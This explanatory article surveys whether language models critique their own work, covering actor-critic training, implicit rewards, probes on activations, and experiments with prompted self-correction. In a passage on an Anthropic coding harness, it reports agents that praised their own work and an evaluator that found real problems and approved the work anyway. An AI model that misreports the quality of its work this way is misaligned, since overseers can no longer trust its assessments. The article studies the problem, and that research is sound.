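# Do language models criticize their own work, and can a critic form inside them?

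## Actors, critics and where a critic can sit

A large language model is a neural network that writes text, and most AI systems that answer questions or write software are built around one. Self-critique here means that a model evaluates work it has produced and acts on the result. Developers often arrange this from outside the model. A program calls the model once to produce something and again to criticize it, then returns the criticism to the model for another attempt. It is harder to tell whether a model also does something like this unprompted, in the middle of its own work. Models learn from human writing, which is full of second thoughts, so a model can write the words of self-criticism without evaluating anything.

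The terms *actor* and *critic* come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In many reinforcement learning systems, the actor chooses the next action and the critic estimates how good a state, a step or a finished answer is.

### Value and temporal-difference error

Suppose a model is halfway through a math problem. A researcher can find out how good its position is by freezing the text at that point and letting the model finish it a hundred times, with some randomness in each attempt. If 60 attempts end in the right answer, the position has a *value* of 0.6. Now the model writes one more line and drops a minus sign. The researcher repeats the test from the new position, and only 20 attempts succeed. The value has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, and the change, −0.4, is the *temporal-difference error* of that line. The error is negative when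 a step goes worse than expected and positive when it goes better.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) put this in symbols in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. Let s_t be the text up to step t, and let r be 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The value is V(s_t) = E[r | s_t], the expected reward if the model continues from there. The temporal-difference error of step t is δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}), where γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less; the example sets it to 1. At the last step, the actual reward r replaces the estimate V(s_t). If the solution with the dropped sign ends in a wrong answer, the errors of the steps after the mistake add up to 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The errors of all the steps then add up to −0.6, the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.6, and two thirds of that total comes from the line with the mistake.

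The value of a partial solution depends on which actor will finish it. If a model nearly always catches its dropped minus signs a few lines later, dropping one would barely lower the value. A critic that estimates value therefore predicts whether the actor will eventually succeed, not whether the latest line is right.

### How a language model writes and learns

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes this in the usual reinforcement learning terms, where the state is the prompt plus everything written so far and the action is the next token. The actor is then the language model.

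The network computes many intermediate numbers, its *activations*, as it turns input text into output probabilities. Activations change with every token, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Much of the research on what models represent looks at the residual stream, which *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) describes as a running vector that each layer reads and adds an update to. All the layers pass information through this vector, so it is a natural place to look for an evaluation that doesn't appear in the model's output.

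Reasoning models write a working text before their final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this text by its common name, "chain of thought"; *reasoning trace* means the same thing. The model reads its trace as it writes, so a doubt written on one line can change what it writes next.

A *scaffold* is the ordinary software around a model. It controls what the model sees, which tools it has and when it runs again. A coding agent, for instance, is a language model plus a scaffold that lets it open files, edit them and run tests.

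Much of the training of reasoning models uses rewards that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. The model attempted math problems and programming tasks, and simple rules scored each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against test cases. Training then adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but nobody scored the content of the reasoning. Its accuracy on a 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Any habit of checking that developed in this training did so because it helped the model produce right answers, or at least did not hinder it.

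### The critic that training leaves behind

A score for a whole answer doesn't show which of its several thousand tokens deserve credit or blame. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the dominant method in the early years of this kind of training, addresses this by training a critic alongside the actor. The critic reads the unfinished text at each token and predicts the final reward. The algorithm uses those predictions to calculate each token's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse the result was than the critic predicted. In the simplest version, the advantage is the temporal-difference error, so the line with the dropped minus sign would receive −0.4 and the sound lines before it would receive little of the blame.

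According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), PPO's critic is usually a second network about the size of the actor. The paper introduced an alternative that takes less compute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO uses the group's average score as the expected score. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct (16 is the number DeepSeek used for each question), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO penalizes the good lines in a failed solution as much as the bad one. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

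*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek-R1 and that some are now bringing them back. It compares more than 1,200 training runs and finds that PPO generally does better when each update draws on few attempts, while GRPO tends to catch up when each update draws on many. A critic reduces the noise in the learning signal but adds errors of its own.

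For self-critique, whether the critic is kept after training matters more than which training method wins. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that most researchers and engineers deployed only the actor from PPO and often never saved the critic. GRPO doesn't train a critic at all. So if part of a deployed model evaluates the model's work, that part has normally had to form within the actor. This is at least plausible, because in one idealized setting an optimal actor's probabilities depend directly on each action's value.

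However, *Learning Without Critics* (2025) points out that the actor and critic sometimes share parameters during PPO training to save memory. In that case, some of what the critic learned could stay in the actor after the critic's output is removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that the public knows little about how companies build their most advanced models. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that a particular commercial product runs with a separate value model.

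### Four places for a critic

Suppose a coding agent is asked to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The agent's function starts with a running maximum of 0, goes through the list and replaces the maximum whenever it finds a larger number. This works on most lists, but given −5, −2 and −9 it returns 0, which is not in the list.

**A separate model call.** The scaffold can send the function to another model call whose only job is to review it. If the reviewer reports that the function fails on negative numbers, the scaffold passes that report back to the coding agent. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built such a system for web applications. One agent wrote the software. Another clicked through the running program as a user would, which gave it evidence the writing agent lacked, and graded the program against written criteria. The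 engineer split the roles because agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it, and because tuning a separate evaluator to be skeptical was far easier than making the writing agent critical of itself. Such an evaluator is an *imposed critic*, meaning that it exists only because the scaffold calls for a review.

**A prompted review in the same conversation.** A user or a scaffold can instead ask the model that wrote the function to review it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used two forms of this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help*. In the shorter form, the model answers, rereads the question and its answer, and then revises. In the longer form, it writes a critique before revising. The model gets no test results, tools or correct answers in either form, and researchers call revision under these conditions *intrinsic self-correction*. "Intrinsic" means only that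 the model gets no outside information to check its answer against. The critic is still imposed, because a prompt asked for it.

**Unprompted checking in the reasoning trace.** A reasoning model may catch the fault before it answers. It might draft the function in its trace, note that every number could be negative, and change the starting value to the first number in the list. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example from R1-Zero's training in which the model stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. The prompt had asked for reasoning followed by an answer and had not mentioned checking.

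Passages like that are easy to overrate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examined the model DeepSeek started from, before any reinforcement learning, and found a fair number of such remarks in its answers to 500 math questions. R1-Zero made them more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

**A signal in the activations.** A network's internal numbers, called activations, may differ between a faulty function and a sound one even when the model writes nothing about the fault. Researchers look for such differences with a *probe*, a small predictor trained to read some quantity from the activations. Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 runs of coding agents on real software projects and trained probes to tell whether the code at each moment passed its tests. Given one moment with passing code and one with failing code, their best probe would rank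 the two correctly about 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared the activations of four models on correct and incorrect solutions to the same tasks. The signal they extracted predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. A coding agent could therefore express full confidence in a faulty function while its activations contained evidence of the fault.

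A signal isn't a critic just because a probe can read it. Silva and colleagues say explicitly that their probes show what the activations contain and leave open whether the agent uses it. Some signals also track something other than errors. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replaced PPO's critic with a simple probe on the actor's own activations, and it predicted success about as well as a separate network of the actor's size. But for each answer, they trained the probe on the scores of the model's *other* answers to the same question, so it learned how well the model does on that question. If the coding agent usually gets the largest-number function right, a probe of this kind could give a high score to the one version that is wrong.

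Every token in the trace is computed from the activations, so a written doubt that reliably follows real mistakes must come from some internal signal. But the activations can also contain a signal that never affects the text.

### What makes self-critique genuine

Genuine self-critique meets three conditions: the evaluation tracks real errors, it changes what the model does, and it occurs without an instruction to review. An *internal critic* is an evaluation that the model computes during its own work, without being told to review, and that changes what the model does. The better it tracks real errors, the better a critic it is.

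To tell whether a model's self-criticism tracks its errors, we have to compare how often it follows faulty work and sound work. If a model writes "wait" after 70% of its faulty functions and 70% of its sound ones, the word carries no information about faults, even if it looks apt in a single transcript. If the rates are 70% and 10%, the word is quite informative. Frequent revision can be just as uninformative as frequent use of "wait". When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues in the word game Codenames, it replaced the clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

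A correct evaluation can also have no effect on what happens next. The Anthropic engineer watched early versions of the evaluator identify real problems, reason that they were minor, and approve the work anyway. If a doubt appears in a written trace, readers can at least see whether the code changes afterward. To test a signal in the activations, researchers have to change it and see whether the model then behaves differently.

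The condition about instructions applies only to the current task. Checking can count as the model's own even if training rewarded it for months, as long as the task includes no instruction to check. But the absence of an instruction is hard to confirm from outside. In the same Anthropic system, the scaffold included an instruction for the writing agent to evaluate its own work at the end of each stage, before the separate evaluator saw it. An observer who read only the agent's output could easily have thought the agent was checking its work unprompted.

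These conditions are about information and behavior, so a system could meet all of them without being aware of doing so.

### Repeated review and recursive critique

Reviewing the same work many times is different from criticizing a review. The Anthropic engineer ran 5 to 15 rounds for each web design, and in every round the evaluator judged the latest version of the page, not an earlier review.

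After a run, the engineer also read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote the evaluator's instructions to correct them. The engineer was criticizing the evaluator's criticism, which makes this *recursive critique*, with a human as the higher-level critic.

A first review of the largest-number function might find that it fails on negative numbers, and a second review, of the corrected code, might find that it crashes on an empty list. Both reviews examine code. Criticism becomes recursive when a further step examines a reviewer's claim, for example by checking the claim that the function also fails on lists with repeated numbers and rejecting it as false. The difference matters in practice because a critic with a settled blind spot may miss the same bug in the fifteenth round as in the first. The Anthropic evaluator at first tested only superficially and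 missed subtler bugs, and the engineer had to correct its judgments over several rounds before it graded reasonably.

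## Why a trained actor might contain a critic

Theory gives a reason to expect a critic to form inside the actor even when training doesn't include one. An actor that chooses well has to favor steps with better prospects, and in one idealized case, exactly how much better those prospects are can be calculated from its probabilities.

### From probabilities to values

The idealized case comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an actor collects rewards plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Let s be the state (for a language model, the text so far), a an action (the next token or step), and π(a|s) the probability that the actor takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total the actor can expect, future bonuses included, if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterward. The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. In each state, the optimal actor picks the probabilities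 that maximize

Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s)].

The Q part of the sum is the expected return, and the rest is τ times the entropy, a standard measure of randomness. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. That is possible only if Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s) is the same number for every action. Call that number V(s). Because the probabilities add up to 1, V(s) also equals the maximum itself, which makes it the value of the state. Rearranging gives

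log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ.

Suppose τ = 1 and a model gives two possible next lines of a solution probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. V(s) cancels when we subtract one line's value from the other's, so the lines differ in value by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. With τ = 0.1, the same probabilities would imply a difference of 0.139. These "soft" values include the bonus for randomness, so neither number is a difference in the chance of a right answer, which could never exceed 1.

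Xu and colleagues use the equation to explain why they looked for value in a model's activations, where they report finding "value neurons". They describe the equation as motivation rather than proof. They also distinguish the soft-optimal V from the quantity they measure, which is the current model's chance of success.

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. This is the equation above with logits in place of Q/τ. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) concludes that every language model is the optimal actor for some reward. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one can work backward from any set of logits to a reward that makes them optimal. For example, a model that always drops minus signs is optimal for a reward that favors dropping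 them. The result bears on correctness only if we also assume that the reward is correctness.

Another gap in the argument is that the probabilities fix the differences between the actions' logits but not the value of the state. Adding 10 to every logit raises V(s) and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model might give two possible next lines probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 both in a solution that is going well and in one that is already ruined. A critic has to distinguish these cases, but the equation doesn't guarantee that any part of the model does.

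A model trained to predict one token at a time can, in principle, look ahead. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows this using the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into next-token probabilities. From this rule, the paper derives a relation in which each token's score is its immediate reward plus the soft value of the text that results. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore take possible continuations into account.

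However, calculating those scores exactly from a score for whole answers is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 20 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible answers to consider, while the reverse conversion takes about a million operations. Training on examples avoids the explicit calculation, but the proof doesn't establish how close a real network comes to the ideal.

### Rewards hidden in the probabilities

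Rafailov and colleagues studied models trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before this training. The *implicit reward* of a token a that follows text s is β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the trained model and the frozen copy, and β is a scaling constant. The reward is positive for tokens that training has made more likely.

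In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward changed mainly at the altered words, even though the training had compared only whole answers. They also had the model keep several candidate texts at once and continue the most probable ones. Keeping five candidates improved the summaries' win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries grew very long and got worse, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit flaws in the implicit reward.

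An implicit reward of this kind compares the actor with the frozen copy. A deployed actor normally runs without that copy, so it can't use this score as it works.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a bolder claim that needs only one model and no preference data. They argue that ordinary next-token training already leaves a general reward function in the logits. For a complete answer, their reward comes to

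r(answer) = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt),

where α plays the part of τ. V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so ranking answers by this reward is the same as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them.

On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can identify the better of two responses, the score from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-trained reward models. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of score raised a math model's average over five benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The reward is the log-probability a fixed copy of the model assigns to an answer, so this training makes already likely answers more likely. Li and colleagues argue that a second round would gain nothing, because the new model is already optimal for the reward extracted from it.

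The proof assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states, but most web text doesn't. Li and colleagues note that answers that occur often in the training data get higher rewards, so a popular misconception could outscore an unfamiliar truth. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes the recovered reward as a measure of the data's logical consistency, which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports.

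Tests have also found weaknesses in implicit rewards. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) started from six language models and trained two kinds of reward model on the same data. One kind used the implicit reward, and the other read a score from the activations through a small added layer. The implicit rewards did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, because raising the probability of one wording may not raise the probability of another with the same meaning. They did as well or better when the subject changed to math or code. For self-critique, this suggests that a judgment of quality may be easier to find in the activations than in the output probabilities.

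Implicit rewards also do not reliably show where a solution went wrong. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training on whole answers determines only the total reward, which can be divided among the steps in many ways. They trained their model to predict eventual success from every partial answer and derived each step's score from the temporal-difference error. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in a solution, this raised a small model's F1 score to 39.1 out of 100, from 27.8 and 25.4 with two earlier kinds of implicit reward, but the model still misplaced or missed many errors.

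### A critic that cannot disagree

Suppose a model drops a minus sign in 60% of its attempts at a line and keeps it in 40%. A critic that only restates these probabilities will score the wrong line higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 at τ = 1. It can flag an unlikely token picked by random sampling, but not a mistake to which the actor assigns the highest probability, where criticism would help most.

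The detailed RM-Bench results fit this, because asking the model about an answer yielded information that the answer's probability had not supplied. On the benchmark's hard pairs, Li and colleagues' probability score was right 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers instead asked the same model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, that score was right 57.8% of the time.

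So a useful critic needs something the actor lacked or failed to use when it chose. We still need a reason to expect the model's own later judgment to be better than its earlier choice.

### Why not get it right the first time?

Checking an answer often takes different knowledge or different work from producing one. This answers the objection that a model able to recognize a wrong answer should have used that knowledge to give the right one.

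Part of the difference is chance. If the software samples the next token from the model's probabilities, it will sometimes pick a poor one that the model gave a low probability. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of such a slip, about 63% of solutions will contain at least one. The software picks the token after the network has finished its calculation, so the network can evaluate a slip only on its next pass. Always picking the most likely token would remove these slips, but not mistakes that the model gives a high probability.

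Checking can also be much easier than producing. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph (a network of points) that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires following it, but finding one is much harder in general unless P = NP. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to give valid routes a higher implicit reward than invalid ones. On new graphs, it gave the valid route the higher reward 99.3% of the time but never generated a valid route.

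A model can recognize valid routes reliably and still rarely produce one. Ten points have 3,628,800 orderings. If a graph has only one cycle through all of them, 20 of those orderings describe it, since the route can start at any point and run in either direction. Suppose a model makes each valid ordering ten times as likely as each invalid one. It would rank every pair correctly but write a valid route only about once in 18,000 tries, because there are so many invalid orderings. Even a critic made from the actor's own probabilities would be useful here. However, the experiment trained the model specifically to verify, so it shows that one set of weights can verify well and generate poorly, but not that ordinary training produces the ability to verify.

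*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference directly. A model answers each question many times and judges its own answers. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, and J(f[w]) the average after using its judgments to filter or reweight them. The *generation-verification gap* is J(f[w]) − J(f).

If 50 of 100 answers are right and the model approves 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, about 67% of the approved answers are right, compared with 50% of all answers. The gap is about 17 percentage points. If the model instead approves 40 right and 40 wrong answers, accuracy stays at 50% and the gap is zero, however confident its verdicts look.

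Song and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and 2024. A Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own written-out checks added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, although the rules for checking a grid are simple. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had not learned to reason well enough to apply them. They also measured the relative gap, the share of the possible improvement that filtering achieves. On math problems, this gap grew with pretraining computation when models wrote out their reasoning and gave a score.

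### Where the gap vanishes

The smallest models in the study had little or no gap on math under nearly all methods of checking. In larger models, the gap shrank almost to zero after two or three rounds of training on answers the model had approved. Their answers also became somewhat less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognize rare but correct ones. When Song and colleagues kept the checking model fixed and improved the model that wrote the answers, the gap narrowed because the remaining errors were harder to detect.

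On trivia questions, which test factual recall, filtering changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point, even for the largest, which answered 41% correctly. If a model doesn't know who won an election, there is little it can calculate to check its answer.

That finding seems to conflict with *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), in which eight open models learned invented facts and could usually recognize a fact before they could produce it. The gap generally closed as training continued, though it persisted in one small model. Further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to produce the original facts declined faster than their ability to recognize them.

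Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If those rates held for the model's own answers, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to about 87%.

These results may well not hold for a model's own errors. The researchers supplied the incorrect scores, whereas a model already rates its own wrong answer as plausible. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, which is closer to self-critique, and found almost no benefit. The two studies also used different models and asked in different ways, so comparing them isn't a clean test. Still, spotting other people's false claims is clearly weaker evidence for an internal critic than spotting one's own.

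Recognition can also go wrong in its own way. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, models began producing the new answer but still accepted the old one too, so a critic like that would approve an outdated answer.

### One pass or many

A later judgment can also draw on more computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking into the Future* that every token gets one pass and the same amount of computation, however difficult it is.

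In a model with 60 layers, layer 30 can use what lower layers have computed for the current token and earlier ones, but not what layer 50 computed for an earlier token. So no matter how long the text is, no chain of calculation inside the activations runs through more than 60 layers. Writing a token avoids this limit because the token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass begins. A written check of 500 tokens can therefore use up to 30,000 layers in sequence. Each token carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000, but later passes can also use the activations computed for earlier tokens.

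The limit affects what kind of critic could work within one pass. A coding model could learn that starting a running maximum at 0 often causes bugs, and a single pass might be enough to detect that risk. Following a loop through 200 rounds, each dependent on the last, would take more than one pass unless the network had learned a shortcut. An evaluation inside one pass is therefore likely to be a quick estimate based on familiar signs of trouble. To work through a new case step by step, a model usually has to write the steps out.

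Experiments on checking also support this. Song and colleagues compared one-word verdicts ("Correct" or "Incorrect") with judgments that included written reasoning. On math, written reasoning gave a positive gap in all the medium and large models, while one-word verdicts sometimes gave none, even in models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. When one model was trained repeatedly, its gap with one-word verdicts also disappeared after a single round. But on Davidson and colleagues' factual questions, more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to overall accuracy. Extra reasoning helps when an answer can be worked out, but it can't retrieve a fact the model never stored in training.

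Researchers have also tried building the evaluation into the network. *Transformers Energized*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes energy-based transformers, which learn to score candidate predictions and then adjust a prediction over several steps to improve its score. The score also indicates how good the result is. In the experiments, these models needed about ten times as much computation as ordinary transformers to predict text equally well. An ordinary transformer has no such built-in score, so any estimate of quality must come from its general training.

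An ordinary actor could still combine a quick estimate with a longer check. If one forward pass detects a familiar sign of trouble, it can raise the probability of a word such as "wait", and the model can use the tokens that follow to find what is wrong.

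## Experiments with prompted review

Asking a model to improve its first answer is the most direct way to test whether it can. The prompt imposes the critic in these experiments, but the results still measure how well the model judges its own finished work. They depend heavily on whether the model receives outside information.

### Three loops from 2023

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and revises it, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback prompt includes examples of feedback that names a specific fault and a remedy. The revision prompt includes all the earlier drafts and feedback. The model repeats the feedback and revision steps for up to four rounds, stopping sooner if the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at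 a time. In its feedback, the model said this was slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, which it used in the next draft.

No outside information enters this loop while it runs, although people wrote the examples in the prompts. Refinement worked well for style and coverage. When GPT-4 judged pairs of dialogue responses, it preferred the refined version 74.6% of the time. But on math problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on math was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it could have flagged at most about a quarter of its errors. The gain in math rose above five points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

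In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor attempts the whole task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model reads it along with the score and writes a note about what went wrong. The scaffold saves up to three of these notes, and the actor starts the task again with them in its prompt.

Here the outside information comes mostly from the evaluator. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, the game signals when a task is complete. A rule written by the researchers also ended any attempt that took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. The model was told whether its answer was wrong but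 never saw the correct answer. With this feedback, accuracy rose 8 points more when the model wrote a reflection than when it saw only its previous attempt. A model may therefore be able to diagnose a failure that it would not have detected on its own.

In *CRITIC* (2023), the model answers, checks the answer with external tools and writes a critique, repeating the process until the answer passes the critique. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a Python interpreter for math and web search for factual questions among these tools. It also lists *CRITIC*'s own trials without tools among the negative results for self-correction.

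### Fixes minus damage

A review can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the review catches, f the share of caught errors that the revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that the revision spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c × f − a × h.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. Its review catches 30% of the 20 wrong answers, which is 6, and the revision fixes half of those, which is 3. If the revision also makes 5% of the 80 right answers wrong, which is 4, accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, even though the model found and fixed some of its errors.

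The same reviewer would help a weaker model. If the model got 60 of 100 answers right, the reviewer would fix 6 wrong answers and spoil 3 right ones, for a gain of three points. If the model got 95 right, review would lower its score by about four points. The break-even accuracy is c × f / (c × f + h), or 75% in this example. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same calculation, with a single "recovery rate" in place of c × f and a "harm rate" for h.

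Several early experiments removed the harm by letting the model revise only its wrong answers. In the first example, this would raise accuracy to 83% without any improvement in the model's judgment.

### Results without the right answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much self-correction depends on access to the correct answers. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the experimenters used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems; CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA.

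| Model and test | First answer | Correct answers decide when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain became a loss, and even the gains are weak evidence of judgment on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who knew only that the first answer was wrong would have a 50% chance of finding the right one in two more guesses. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

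On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse, so its accuracy fell. In one problem, yogurts were sold at four for $5, and GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that two a day for 30 days would cost $75. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake, and its revised answer was wrong.

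The wording of the review prompt affected how much accuracy fell. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to report any serious problems, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round. It fell only to 58.0% when they asked the model to verify the answer and explain. None of the three wordings they tried raised accuracy for Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo.

Some of the success of *Self-Refine* also came from weak first prompts. One of its tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make it clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt included a question about which were missing. In Huang and colleagues' replication, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, the first draft reached 81.8%, and self-correction lowered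 it to 75.1%. Gains credited to critique can also come from extra attempts. In the same paper, copies of a model that debated math problems scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over the same number of independent answers scored 88.2%.

### Conditions for a useful review

Kamoi and colleagues checked, for each published method, whether the first answer was as good as the model could make it with the information available. If the reviewer can search the web and the writer can't, the revised answer may be better simply because of the search. Giving only the reviewer a code interpreter is fairer, because there is usually nothing to run until the model has written some code.

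By this standard, they found no convincing case in which prompted models improved their answers on general tasks using only their own feedback. The main obstacle was unreliable feedback, since models could usually revise well once they had accurate information about what was wrong. Review worked when tools supplied that information or after large-scale training on feedback.

The survey also found some tasks where a model could correct its own answers without outside help, because checking was much easier than answering. One example is naming politicians born in New York. The model can check its list by asking separately where each person was born, and each of these questions is easier than producing the whole list. Another is the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24 and can check the result by doing the arithmetic.

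The main survey covers work up to May 2024, before reasoning models became common. Later studies find more gains, but the cause is not always the one their overall results suggest.

### Larger benchmarks and newer models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven sets. Across several models, Self-Refine raised average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 75.1% to 81.8%, but it gained only about one point on everyday knowledge. Reflexion without external tools lowered accuracy on five of the six sets it was tested on, by as much as 19 points on GSM8K.

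The largest gain was on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and some models started below 10%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the first answers had a problem with format or prompting, which the review step repaired. On GSM8K, a single pass with a prompt to reason step by step reached 92.0%, slightly above Self-Refine's 91.7%. On MATH, step-by-step prompting did worse than the plain prompt, so it doesn't explain all of the gain from Self-Refine.

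Tie and colleagues also measured fixes and damage separately. They collected right and wrong answers from different models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review them using Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to check an answer and then answers them. It corrected 52.1% of the wrong HotpotQA answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. If those rates held for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answers on HotpotQA, which were already 88.3% correct, the review would add only about 0.2 percentage points. On GPQA, it corrected fewer wrong answers (31.6%) and spoiled more right ones (8.1%), but the same calculation gives a gain of about 19 points because only 32.3% of its first answers were correct.

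Stav and colleagues found the clearest gains on Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem in which the solver assigns "true" or "false" to variables so that every clause in a formula holds. As with Hamiltonian cycles, a solution can be much easier to check than to find. Across five models, a review without tools removed an average of 66% of the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. This is good evidence that current models can check their own work when the task allows it, although the review prompt helped somewhat by telling them to go through the clauses one by one.

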